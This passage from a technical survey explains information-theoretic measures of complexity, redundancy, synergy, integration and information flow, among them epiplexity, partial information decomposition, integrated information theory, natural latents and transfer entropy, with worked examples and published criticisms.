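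The usual reply that approximations are good enough works better for K than for sophistication. The length of a compressed file plus the length of the program that unpacks it gives an upper bound on K. But to show that a set S qualifies for sophistication, one has to show that x has *no* short description given S, which a compressor cannot do.

People also have to decide which part of an object is regular. In a recording of a telephone call, a linguist would treat the crackle as noise and the speech as structure, but an engineer looking for a faulty cable might do the opposite. The recording's effective complexity therefore depends on who is measuring it. Sophistication avoids this choice by counting every regularity that shortens the description, but it can be low for things that look very complex. Finzi and colleagues give the example of the swirls in two mixing fluids. With unlimited computing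 time, one could in principle reproduce the swirls from the laws of fluid motion and suitable random starting conditions. Only the laws count as regular, and they are short, so the sophistication is low. By the same reasoning, a rainforest might have a low sophistication. For strings whose sophistication is high, the running time of the best program grows faster than any computable function of the sophistication, so nobody could run such a program for a large value.

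### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues conclude that a measure must also account for the observer's computing time. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human from nothing but the rules and games against itself. Its learned parameters fill megabytes, but a short program generated all of its training, so they contain almost no information as measured by K.

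Their measure is epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Let X be a random data set and T a limit on computing time. Consider every program P that can both generate data and calculate its probability P(X) within T steps. Let P* be the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ (1 / P(X))

This total is the cost of describing the data in two parts, first the model and then the data given the model. The two terms have separate names:

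epiplexity = length of P*

time-bounded entropy = average of log₂ (1 / P*(X))

Epiplexity is low for coin tosses, because the best model is a very short program that gives every string the same probability. It is also low for the alternating sequence. It should be low for the digits of π too, since an observer with enough time uses the short program that computes them, and an observer without enough time treats them as coin tosses.

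The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. (Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it.) The Shannon entropy of the output is at most k, and its K is at most about k. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is nearly n and the epiplexity nearly constant, so for an observer with limited time the output is pure noise. On similar assumptions, they prove a weaker positive result, that some data sets have an epiplexity of at least about log n, a bound that grows very slowly with n. The proof doesn't identify any of these data sets.

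Putting a time limit on sophistication would make it roughly the same small constant for every string, so it would not give the same results. A short program can run any other program and stop it when time runs out. This program could serve as the "regular part" of every string, with everything else counted as data.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into them. Their simpler, "prequential" estimate adds up the network's extra surprise during training:

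Σ [surprise at item i when it arrives − surprise of the final network at item i]

The prequential estimate is the area under the training curve and above its final level. The excess entropy E is a similar area, but its observer already knows all the probabilities and lacks only a record of the past, whereas the network has to learn the probabilities. The prequential estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A stricter "requential" estimate counts the bits needed to guide a student network with data from a teacher network. It takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute and usually gives a value several times smaller, though the two estimates tend to rank data sets in a similar order.

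#### Experiments

The clearest experiment uses systems that roughly resemble a crystal, a gas and something in between. These systems are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead.

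| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the network quickly learned to predict almost perfectly | low | low |
| 30 | the network made no progress | maximal | close to zero |
| 54 | the network kept improving slowly | medium | high |

All three programs are equally short, so K cannot explain the difference.

A follow-up experiment with rule 54, in which networks predicted 64 steps ahead, shows how much the result depends on the computing budget. For networks that predicted the final row directly, epiplexity at first rose with the budget, probably because they learned more about the moving patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out 16 stages along the way did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the short rule and were just applying it. More computing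 power can therefore make the same data look simpler, though Finzi and colleagues expect this to be unusual for natural data.

They also tested whether epiplexity predicts how useful data are for other tasks. They trained networks on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. The second order, in which the network has to work out how the game reached that position, had higher epiplexity. After further training, networks from both orders solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison on two tasks, and only one task showed a difference.

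Finzi and colleagues compared text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, although the images contained the most total information, more than 99 per cent of it random detail. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than training on images. They extend the comparison to larger data sets with published formulas for how prediction improves with scale. For a trillion tokens (pieces of text or image) and unlimited computing power, they calculate an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits for text, or 3 per cent of the total information, and about 5 billion bits for images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 0.15 per cent. These figures use the prequential method, so they may be several times too high.

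#### Objections

Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is relevant to a given task. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can fall sharply once the learner has the simulator's code. Epiplexity therefore depends on what the observer already knows, as well as on computing time. The term has also begun to take on a second meaning. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses it both for Finzi and colleagues' quantity and for the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the structure of its environment.

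A more basic problem is that the definition can count arbitrary facts as structure. Suppose that a data set consists of repeated entries from a directory of 1,000 people with random ten-digit telephone numbers. A program that contains the directory is about 33,000 bits longer than one that doesn't, but the numbers in the data then add no surprise. A program without the directory can store each number when it first appears, but those first appearances add about 33,000 bits of surprise. The total of length and surprise therefore differs between the two programs only by a constant that depends on the programming language. If the program with the directory has the smaller total, the epiplexity is about 33,000 bits, nearly all of them noise by any ordinary standard. Otherwise, the epiplexity is tiny. An additive constant that can safely be ignored for K thus determines almost the whole value of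 the epiplexity here.

The same problem arises for any data set, not just directories, because a short program can start out knowing nothing and learn as it goes. With ample computing power, the prequential method gives a trained network the same total as such a learner, so the method can't show that the best program contains what the network learned. But the requential estimates are usually smaller, which suggests that storing the trained network gives a shorter total in practice.

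The directory also shows how epiplexity could fail the optimisation test. A network trained on the entries has to memorise the numbers, and both estimates would count them towards epiplexity, so someone could raise a data set's epiplexity by filling it with directories. Epiplexity has done well under weaker optimisation. An existing method of choosing training data favours sources on which a model is improving fastest, which roughly amounts to raising the prequential estimate. With a model of 1.3 billion parameters and 125 billion tokens of text, this method led to higher measured epiplexity and better results on other tasks than ordinary sampling did. Stronger tests may not be practical yet, because according to *Compositional Objectives* (2026) neither estimate naturally provides a signal that takes little compute to obtain, which a network would need to optimise epiplexity directly.

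### One name or several

Most of the disagreement about leakage and memory disappeared once people specified the attacker or the task. The same approach resolves part of the dispute about complexity. Finzi and colleagues describe epiplexity as a time-limited version of sophistication, defined for random data instead of single strings. Sophistication, effective complexity and epiplexity can therefore be treated as one concept, the length of a description of an object's regularities. The observer's time, knowledge and interests are unstated parameters of this concept. It still lacks a satisfactory definition, because sophistication ignores the limits of real observers and the value of epiplexity can depend on the choice of programming language.

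No such argument derives C from that concept. A pattern of 1,000 random digits has a C of 10 bits however much time the observer has, and at the onset of chaos C is infinite even though the rule fits on one line. E and C have precise meanings, but the theorems behind them concern prediction, so "memory" is a better name for what they measure. Logical depth is measured in computing steps instead of bits, although researchers have proved a link between very large depth and very large sophistication. The word "complexity" therefore seems to cover several concepts. They share the crystal-and-gas requirement, but it is too weak to define any of them.

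## Redundancy, synergy and integration among several variables

The measures so far have mostly related two things, such as a secret and a leak or a past and a future. Words like "shared", "joint" and "integrated" often describe three or more variables, and Shannon's quantities cannot always distinguish different kinds of dependence among them. *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (James and Crutchfield, 2016) shows this with two systems of three variables. Each variable takes four equally likely values, which we can write as two bits.

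In the first system, each pair of variables has a bit of its own in common. If a, b and c are independent fair bits, then

X = (a, c), Y = (a, b), Z = (b, c)

In the second system, all three variables contain the same fair bit s, and an exclusive-or connects their other bits. If s, u and v are independent fair bits, then

X = (s, u), Y = (s, v), Z = (s, u xor v)

James and Crutchfield call the first system dyadic and the second triadic. In both systems, each variable contains two independent bits, and any two variables together contain three bits. For X and Y, these are a, b and c in the dyadic system and s, u and v in the triadic one. Any two variables determine the third, so it adds no information.

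| Entropy (bits) | Dyadic | Triadic |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable alone | 2 | 2 |
| Each pair | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

For three variables, every conditional entropy and every mutual information, conditional or not, is a sum or difference of these seven entropies, so no formula built from them can distinguish the two systems. For example, I(X;Y) and I(X;Y|Z) are both 1 bit in both systems, but for different reasons. In the dyadic system, X and Y share the bit a whether or not Z is known. In the triadic system, they share the bit s. Conditioning on Z removes s, because Z contains it, but Z also determines whether u and v are equal, which gives X and Y a new shared bit in its place.

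James and Crutchfield tabulate 21 measures, including the product of entropy and disequilibrium, and only three of them differ between the systems. One is the Gács–Körner common information, the entropy of the largest variable that one can compute from each of X, Y and Z alone. It is 0 bits for the dyadic system and 1 bit for the triadic one, where that variable is s. The other two are versions of the intrinsic mutual information, the smallest value of I(X;Y|Z′) over all Z′ produced by processing Z. This is 1 bit for the dyadic system, since processing Z does not affect a, and 0 bits for the triadic system, since one can keep s and discard Z's other bit.

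They also ran ten standard algorithms for finding networks of dependence, and all ten returned three unconnected variables. They attribute this to the systems' structure, which no network of the required kind can represent. That does not really explain the result, because each pair of variables shares a whole bit, which a pairwise test should detect.

The problem could arise in an experiment. James and Crutchfield imagine three probes in a cluster of neurons, each touching two neurons and giving one of four values depending on which are active. Three pairs of synchronised neurons would produce the dyadic statistics, but Shannon quantities computed from the probes could not rule out the triadic arrangement. They fail because each probe's reading, which combines two neurons, is treated as one variable. If the experimenter could record each neuron separately, entropies would distinguish the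 two arrangements, since three of the triadic system's six bits are always equal.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The best-known attempt at a finer analysis is partial information decomposition. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about a target Y. Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. The parts have to add up as follows:

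I(Y;X₁) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(Y;X₂) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(Y;X₁,X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

redundant − synergistic = I(Y;X₁) + I(Y;X₂) − I(Y;X₁,X₂)

The right-hand side, called the co-information, equals the earlier three-variable formula that gave −1 bit for the exclusive-or. The negative value means that there is more synergy than redundancy. This explanation is a good argument for the framework. But there are three equations and four unknowns, so one of the parts has to be defined separately.

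Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy and gave three axioms for it. The order of the sources should not matter. The redundancy of a single source should be its mutual information with the target. And adding a source should never increase redundancy, and should leave it unchanged if the new source contains one of the old ones. Many measures satisfy these axioms. Theirs starts with the information that a source gives about one particular outcome y:

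I(Y=y;X) = Σ P(x|y) log₂ [ P(y|x) / P(y) ]

For each outcome they take the smallest value that any source achieves, and then average over outcomes.

One of Williams and Beer's examples is equivalent to a case in which three people, A, B and C, are equally likely to have broken a window. One witness can say only whether it was B, and the other only whether it was C. Each witness gives 0.918 bits, of which 0.585 are redundant and 0.333 are unique by Williams and Beer's measure. Together, the two witnesses give a further 0.333 bits of synergy. Williams and Beer interpret the redundancy as either witness cutting the suspects from three to two. But if A did it, one witness rules out B and the other rules out C, which are different facts.

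Malte Harder, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani made this objection to Williams and Beer's measure in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), using a cleaner example now called the two-bit copy. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be the pair (X₁, X₂). Each source provides 1 bit about every outcome, so the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, although one source reveals only the first half of Y and the other only the second. The measure compares the amounts of information the sources provide, regardless of whether the information is the same. Harder and colleagues proposed the *identity property*, which requires the redundancy of two sources about the pair they form to equal the mutual information between them, which is zero in this case.

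Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain why some researchers don't accept zero by renaming the four values of Y as A, B, C and D. If X₁ is 0, Y cannot be C or D, and if X₂ is 0, Y cannot be B or D. When both are 0, both sources rule out D, which looks like shared information. One measure based on such shared exclusions gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, according to Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*.

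How this dispute is resolved determines whether the decomposition can tell the dyadic and triadic systems apart. With Z as the target, the dyadic system amounts to a two-bit copy, since X supplies c, Y supplies b, and a is irrelevant. Williams and Beer's measure gives each system 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. James and Crutchfield use a later measure, BROJA, which gives the expected answer of only unique information in the dyadic system, and 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy in the triadic one.

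BROJA defines redundancy as the largest co-information achievable by changing how the sources relate to each other while keeping each source's relation to the target fixed. In the triadic system, such a change can remove the exclusive-or relation but leaves the shared bit s, so the redundancy is 1 bit.

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) compares many measures on small examples. The table gives redundancy and then synergy, in bits. The second column uses the Hi-Fi method, which always gives the smallest values that keep all four parts non-negative. In these five cases, Williams and Beer's measure gives the largest.

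| Sources and target | Smallest possible | BROJA | Williams and Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent reports of a coin toss, each wrong one time in ten | 0.32 / 0 | 0.53 / 0.21 | 0.53 / 0.21 |
| Two fair bits; target is 1 only if both are 1 | 0 / 0.19 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.50 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Dyadic system | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Triadic system | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

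In the first row, each report gives 0.53 bits about the toss, and the two together give 0.74. BROJA assigns no unique information to either report, because they are equally reliable and nobody making a decision from one would do better with the other. Hi-Fi assigns 0.21 bits of unique information to each, because each report adds that much to the other. Both are reasonable meanings of "unique". BROJA's is supported by a theorem that a source's unique information is zero exactly when one could imitate that source by adding noise to the other. As with secrecy, the theorem covers only the zero case and doesn't establish how much a nonzero amount matters.

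For two sources, the measures differ by a single number. Van Santen and colleagues prove that switching from one measure to another subtracts the same amount of information from each unique part and adds it to both redundancy and synergy. They also show that several measures, including BROJA, have a common form. Each takes the largest co-information (or zero, if that is larger) among systems that share certain features with the real one, and the measures differ in which features they hold fixed. "Redundant" therefore has an unstated parameter, as "leaks" and "remembers" did. Some claims hold for any choice. For example, if the co-information is negative, every decomposition without negative parts contains some synergy.

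### Three or more sources

With three sources, the decomposition has 18 parts but only 7 equations to determine them, and with four it has 166 parts and 15 equations. Some of the new parts mix redundancy with synergy, such as information that is available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together. Some properties that each seem reasonable on their own also become incompatible, so no choice of measure can satisfy them all.

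In *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), Johannes Rauh and colleagues proved the best-known conflict. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let X₃ be their exclusive-or, and let the target be all three. Any two sources determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of any two of them. Since each pair is independent, the identity property allows no redundancy between any two sources. Each source gives 1 bit about the target, so without overlap the three would give 3 bits, but the target contains only 2. At least one part of the decomposition must therefore be negative. Matthias and colleagues show that the proof works with weaker assumptions than Rauh and colleagues made, because it uses the identity property only for independent sources and does not require redundancy to fall as sources are added. However, it relies on the unstated assumption that relabelling the target changes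 nothing.

Matthias and colleagues also prove a conflict that already arises with two sources and does not involve the identity property. They ask for three things that hold for mutual information:

- no part is negative
- relabelling a variable makes no difference
- redundancy about a pair (T₁, T₂) is the redundancy about T₁ plus the redundancy about T₂ once one knows T₁

Let the sources X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let the target consist of X₁ and W, where W is X₁ xor X₂. If we consider X₁ first, the sources share no information about it, because X₂ is independent of it. Once we know X₁, the first source gives no further information about W, so the total redundancy is 0. If we consider W first, neither source alone gives any information about it. But once we know W, each source determines X₁, so they share 1 bit. Changing the order of the two halves of the target therefore changes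 the redundancy from 0 to 1 bit. Any two of the three properties are compatible, so a measure has to give up only one.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that the problem lies in the list of parts itself. They build two systems, each with three sources and a three-bit target. In both, each bit of the target is available from one source alone or from the other two together, so it is natural to assign 1 bit to each of three parts. In one system the three target bits are independent, and the sources give 3 bits about the target. In the other, one target bit is the exclusive-or of the other two, and the sources give only 2 bits. They conclude that the parts cannot determine the total, whatever axioms one chooses. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) contains a similar theorem.

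This seems too strong. Matthias and colleagues require by definition that the parts sum to the total, and Williams and Beer's measure satisfies this for any number of sources without negative parts. But Lyu and colleagues have shown that such a measure must sometimes contradict the natural description of each part, which is still a serious problem for anyone who wanted the parts because of those descriptions.

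Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and report no consensus. They check every measure against every proposed property and encode the known theorems in an automatic prover, partly because some published results had turned out to be wrong. Researchers have tried giving up each of the conflicting properties. Some allow negative parts and interpret them as misinformation. Others drop the identity property, or let the result depend on how the target's values are labelled. Artemy Kolchinsky keeps redundancy but defines synergy separately, so the usual equations no longer link them. Matthias and colleagues think invariance under relabelling is the hardest property to abandon, because uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

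These results count against a single true name for "redundancy", because they show that no measure can combine certain properties that many people would have considered part of the concept. This differs from the case of leakage, where each competing measure was correct for some attacker.

### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a quantity, Φ, that he intends as a measure of how far a whole system exceeds its parts. Its formula has changed several times. A simple version, which Adam Barrett and Anil Seth proposed in 2011, takes the information that the whole system's past gives about its present and subtracts the information that each part's past gives about its own present:

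I(whole's past; whole's present) − Σ I(part's past; part's present)

One evaluates this for the division of the system that loses least, after adjusting for the sizes of the parts.

For two sources and one target, the whole minus the parts equals synergy minus redundancy. It is therefore 0 both for the dyadic system, which has neither under BROJA, and for the triadic system, which has 1 bit of each.

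The same cancellation can hide a real interaction over time. Suppose a machine has two parts, each holding two bits. The first bit is the same in both parts and never changes. At each step, the second bit of part one becomes the exclusive-or of the two second bits, while the second bit of part two becomes a fresh coin toss. The machine's past gives 2 bits about its present, one from the permanent bit and one from the exclusive-or. Each part's past gives only the permanent bit about its own present. Subtracting the parts' information from the whole's gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for two independent parts. With only the permanent bits, the result would be −1.

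Tononi's own formulas avoid negative values. In the version he published with David Balduzzi in 2008, Φ is a divergence, calculated as if all earlier states had been equally likely. This makes the past states of the parts independent, so they cannot hold copies of the same bit. On average, the divergence then equals the subtraction above. It may still be a net figure, as in the second row of the table, where the whole exceeds the parts by 0.19 bits. That could be 0.19 bits of synergy, or 0.50 bits of synergy minus 0.31 bits of redundancy. James and Crutchfield add that integrated information depends heavily on the rules by which a system changes, so one cannot compute it from a probability distribution alone.

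In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in an exchange with Tononi on Aaronson's blog. He argued that very simple systems can have an enormous Φ. His original examples came from the theory of error-correcting codes, and the discussion soon turned to a plain square grid of exclusive-or gates.

To see why a grid scores well, suppose that each gate's next value is the exclusive-or of its own value and those of its immediate neighbours, and cut a grid with m rows down the middle. Every gate beside the cut has an input on the far side, so someone who sees only one half knows nothing about what those gates will do next. This loses 1 bit per row on each side. If no two states of the grid lead to the same next state, the whole grid therefore carries exactly 2m bits more information about its next state than the two halves carry separately about theirs. Other ways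 of cutting the grid into equal halves also sever a number of connections that grows with m, so a big enough grid can have a Φ as large as one likes. Aaronson concluded that, according to the theory, a sufficiently large grid would be more conscious than a human being, although it does nothing anyone would call intelligent.

Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious, but replied that intuition is a poor guide to unfamiliar systems and that a theory which explains the evidence from human brains should take precedence over it. He also gave the example of staring at a blank wall, an experience that seems empty but contains a whole expanse of space, with countless places and relations between them. He pointed out that some visual areas of the brain are arranged rather like grids. Aaronson answered that a theory of consciousness has to agree with the clearest cases, because otherwise it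 is unclear what the theory is about.

The grid was designed to make Φ large, so it is an optimisation test. Φ fails as a measure of consciousness unless one gives up the intuition that a grid is not conscious, as Tononi does in his reply. It does rather better as a measure of integration, since one cannot predict how half of the grid will behave from that half alone, and error-correcting codes are useful partly because they spread each piece of a message over many symbols. Aaronson's example is therefore mainly evidence against inferring consciousness from integration.

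### Abstractions and natural latents

John Wentworth's work on abstraction also relies on redundancy, but on the strict kind that can be recovered exactly from separate parts. He began by asking what information about a thing is still relevant far away. His Telephone Theorem (2021) concerns a chain of messages M₀, M₁, M₂, …, each depending only on the one before. By the data-processing inequality, I(M₀;Mₙ) never increases with n, and since it cannot fall below zero, it must level off. The theorem adds that, in the limit, any information that survives is contained in some quantity that every message passes on perfectly.

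The idea of the proof is simple. If a step loses no information about M₀, the messages before and after it must support the same beliefs:

P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁)

One can calculate these beliefs from either message, so they are the conserved quantity. This resembles the construction of causal states, which also groups observations that justify the same beliefs.

When friends pass the result of a coin toss down a chain and each misreports it one time in ten, no information about the toss is conserved in the limit. After ten reports, the mutual information between the toss and the latest report is down to 0.008 bits. In a box of gas, collisions soon make the molecules' starting positions useless for prediction, but the total energy is conserved. The theorem describes only the limit, however. If each friend erred one time in a million, about 0.99 bits would remain after a thousand retellings,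 although the mutual information would still approach zero as the chain grew.

Wentworth and David Lorell's later definition does not need a chain. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the world and Λ is some variable that summarises them. In its simplest form, Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0, so Λ accounts for everything the parts have in common
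- redundancy: H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0, so either part alone determines Λ

A fly in a two-room house is an approximate example, if it crosses a room in seconds but changes rooms only once a day. Its position now and its position ten minutes later each reveal the room, and once the room is known, the first position gives almost no further information about the second. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a random process of this type, with fast and slow changes, as an example.

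The main result has a short proof. Let M be any variable that satisfies mediation, and R any variable that satisfies redundancy. Given M, anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. R can be computed from either, so given M, R is independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so M determines R. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. It is therefore the smallest variable that mediates between the parts and the largest that can be computed from either part alone, and any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other.

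Wentworth and Lorell use this to study translation. Two agents may make identical predictions about the world while explaining it with different hidden variables. If one agent's variable is a natural latent, and the other's accounts for the dependence between the same parts, the second is guaranteed to determine the first. The 2025 paper proves that the two conditions are both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. It suggests that words could refer to natural latents, and that a scientist who works with them can expect a later theory to preserve them. It also suggests that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, but offers this as an intuition, not a theorem. The agents would still have to work out which parts of the world each word concerns.

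This is strong evidence for the definition, because neither condition stipulates translation. However, natural latents may not exist. For example, two independent reports of a coin toss have no exact natural latent if each is wrong one time in ten. The toss mediates between them, but neither report determines it. Since almost everything is noisy, Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of their theorems that tolerate small errors in the conditions and don't require the parts to fully determine Λ. Redundancy then requires only that, given one part, the other adds nothing about Λ.

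Small errors cannot always be achieved, even in a favourable case. One example is a long record of tosses of a coin with unknown bias, where the two parts are the two halves of the record. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. But the information that L tosses give about it grows like ½ log₂ L, so the second half adds about half a bit to what the first half revealed, however long the record is. The error depends strongly on how the record is divided. If each toss is a separate part, and the condition is only that the other tosses make any single toss superfluous, the error for 1,000 tosses is less than a thousandth of a bit.

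For systems with more than two parts, Wentworth and Lorell have used both a strict redundancy condition, in which each part alone determines Λ, and a looser one, in which the remaining parts still determine Λ after any one is removed. Under the strict condition, neither the dyadic nor the triadic system has a natural latent. No bit appears in all three dyadic variables, and although s appears in all three triadic ones, it does not account for the exclusive-or. Under the looser condition, both systems have a natural latent. Because any two variables determine the third, however, this latent is the complete state of the system and is of little use as a summary.

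## Information flow, boundaries and modules

Information that flows from the eye to the brain, or from one market to another, does not leave its source as water would. No law conserves the total amount of information either, so nobody can track a flow by measuring what the source has lost. With a good definition of flow, we could define a boundary as a surface that little information crosses, and a module as a part that exchanges little information with the rest of the system.

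### Transfer entropy

The time-delayed mutual information, I(Xₜ;Yₜ₊₁), is the obvious measure of information flow from a process X to a process Y, but it can be large even when nothing passes between them. For example, two clocks that alternate between tick and tock share 1 bit at every step even if they have never been connected.

In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed to remove such shared history by conditioning on Y's own past:

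transfer entropy from X to Y = I(Yₜ₊₁; past of X | past of Y)

The transfer entropy between the clocks is 0, because each clock's past already predicts its next state. If X is a fresh coin toss at every step and Y copies the previous toss, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from X to Y and 0 from Y to X, so the measure also shows the direction of influence. Estimating it requires only a record of the two processes, which makes it convenient for systems that are hard to experiment on, and neuroscientists have used it widely on recordings of brain activity.

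The size of the transfer entropy is less reliable when the variables are continuous. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove under mild conditions that if the present states of X and Y exactly determine Y's next state, the transfer entropy is either zero or infinite. Suppose one rule for Y's next state adds X and Y, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and keeps the part after the decimal point, while another rule multiplies the sum by 100 first. The transfer entropy is infinite for both rules, although somebody who knows X and Y to two decimal places can roughly predict the result of the first rule but not of the second.

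Their remedy is to sort the values into bins. They test it on a rule that multiplies a single random number by d and keeps the fractional part. With 300 bins, the mutual information between input and output is 7.23 bits for d = 2 and 4.91 bits for d = 10. This ranking makes sense, but halving the width of the bins adds 1 bit to each figure. Transfer entropies from continuous recordings can therefore be compared only if they are calculated with the same bins.

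### Exclusive-or and the fixed cycle

Ryan James, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield argued in 2016 that transfer entropy can overestimate flow and underestimate influence. It might overestimate flow when, at each step, X is a fresh coin toss and Y's next state is the exclusive-or of X and Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is then 1 bit, although X alone gives no information about Y's next state. This bit is purely synergistic, meaning that it comes only from knowing X and Y together, so one could equally credit it to Y. Schreiber had thought of conditioning as a way to remove shared information, but in this example it introduces a dependence between X and Y's next state.

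Whether 1 bit is the wrong answer depends on what "flow" means. Suppose someone tosses a coin and flips a light switch if it lands heads. The coin toss determines whether the light changes, so 1 bit is a fair measure of its influence. It also fairly measures what an observer learns about the coin if they remember whether the light was on before, but a person who walks in afterwards learns nothing about the coin.

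Transfer entropy can also miss information flow that does exist. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example in which two systems, X and Y, start in opposite states and each copies the other at every step, so both alternate between 0 and 1. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 0 because Y's past predicts its future perfectly, yet every state of Y is copied from X. The paper compares this with two systems that never interact and simply invert their own states at each step. Information passes between the systems only in the first case, but both cases produce the same records, so no measure calculated from observed probabilities alone can tell them apart.

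Noise makes the transfer entropy positive again, but Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) argue in *Quantifying causal influences* that it still behaves wrongly. Suppose each system miscopies the other one time in ten. The mutual information between a state and its copy is 0.53 bits, but the transfer entropy is only 0.21 bits, because Y's state two steps earlier already predicts fairly well what it will copy next. If the error rate falls to one in a hundred, the mutual information rises to 0.92 bits but the transfer entropy drops to 0.06, so the measured flow falls as the connection improves.

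### Flow as a shared secret

In *Modes of Information Flow*, James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018) attribute these failures to treating flow as one thing. To isolate the part that belongs to X and Y alone, they borrow a test from cryptography. Alice sees X's present state, Bob sees Y's next state, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees Y's present state. Alice and Bob may talk in public. Information flows "intrinsically" from X to Y if Alice and Bob can agree on a key that Eve doesn't know, and the amount of flow is the rate at which they can produce that key.

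Calculating that rate is generally too hard, so they use an upper bound, the intrinsic mutual information that separated the dyadic and triadic systems:

I(X;Y↓Z) = min I(X;Y|Z′)

As before, Z′ can be any variable made by processing Z. The bound holds because a key that is secret from Eve stays secret if she discards some of what she knows.

For the exclusive-or, Z is Y's present state, and conditioning on all of it gives 1 bit. If Eve discards all of Z, then Z′ is a constant and I(X;Y|Z′) is the mutual information between X and Y's next state, which is 0. This is the lowest possible value, so the intrinsic mutual information is 0. For the clocks, the minimum is also 0, but Eve reaches it by leaving Z unchanged. *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) describes these as the two extremes of the measure, where it reduces to ordinary and conditional mutual information, respectively.

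Sometimes the conditional mutual information is lowest when Eve discards only part of Z. Suppose that half the time X and Y are independent fair bits and Z is their exclusive-or, and the other half all three show the same letter, A or B with equal probability. The mutual information of X and Y is 1.5 bits, and conditioning on Z reduces it to 0.5 bits. If Eve merges her 0 and 1 into a single symbol but keeps the letters, conditioning on the result reduces it to 0, so the intrinsic mutual information is 0.

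James and colleagues use the measure to split the older ones. Time-delayed mutual information is intrinsic flow plus shared flow, and transfer entropy is intrinsic flow plus synergistic flow. This explains well why the two older measures disagree, but it doesn't help with the fixed cycle, where the intrinsic flow is 0 whether or not the systems interact. Their own simulations contain a less artificial version of the problem, in which one chaotic system drives another. Once the coupling strength passes about 0.43, the two systems synchronise and the intrinsic flow vanishes, even though the coupling is stronger than before.

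An application to the stock market also suggests that intrinsic flow is not influence. James and colleagues recorded whether the S&P 500 index and 252 of its stocks rose or fell each day from 2000 to 2008. They found statistically significant intrinsic flow from the index to 80 of the stocks and none from any stock to the index, and describe the index as driving the stocks. But the index is an average calculated from stock prices. Traders may react to it, but the same pattern could arise if some stocks' prices responded to news a day late. The flows were also tiny, mostly well below 0.005 bits. Later critics found that tests based on the intrinsic measure give false positives more often than tests based on transfer entropy. James and colleagues now recommend using transfer entropy to decide whether there is a flow and the intrinsic measure only to estimate its size.

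### Measuring flow by intervention

To separate the two versions of the fixed cycle, one has to interfere with them. Write do(x) for setting X to the value x by hand, whatever its usual causes would have made it. The notation is Judea Pearl's. Ay and Polani's information flow is the mutual information between the value somebody sets and the result:

I(X→Y) = Σ P(x) P(y|do(x)) log₂ [ P(y|do(x)) / Σ P(x′) P(y|do(x′)) ]

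The inner sum runs over x′. They compare the method to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. In another version, the experimenter also sets other variables Z. The flow is 1 bit when the two systems copy each other and 0 when they invert their own states.

The result can depend on situations that never occur naturally. Suppose X, Y and Z are always equal when nobody intervenes. Z might copy X regardless of Y, or it might copy X only when X and Y agree and otherwise be set by a coin toss. Again the records are identical, but when an experimenter sets both X and Y, Ay and Polani's measure gives 1 bit of flow from X to Z in the first arrangement and 0.31 bits in the second.

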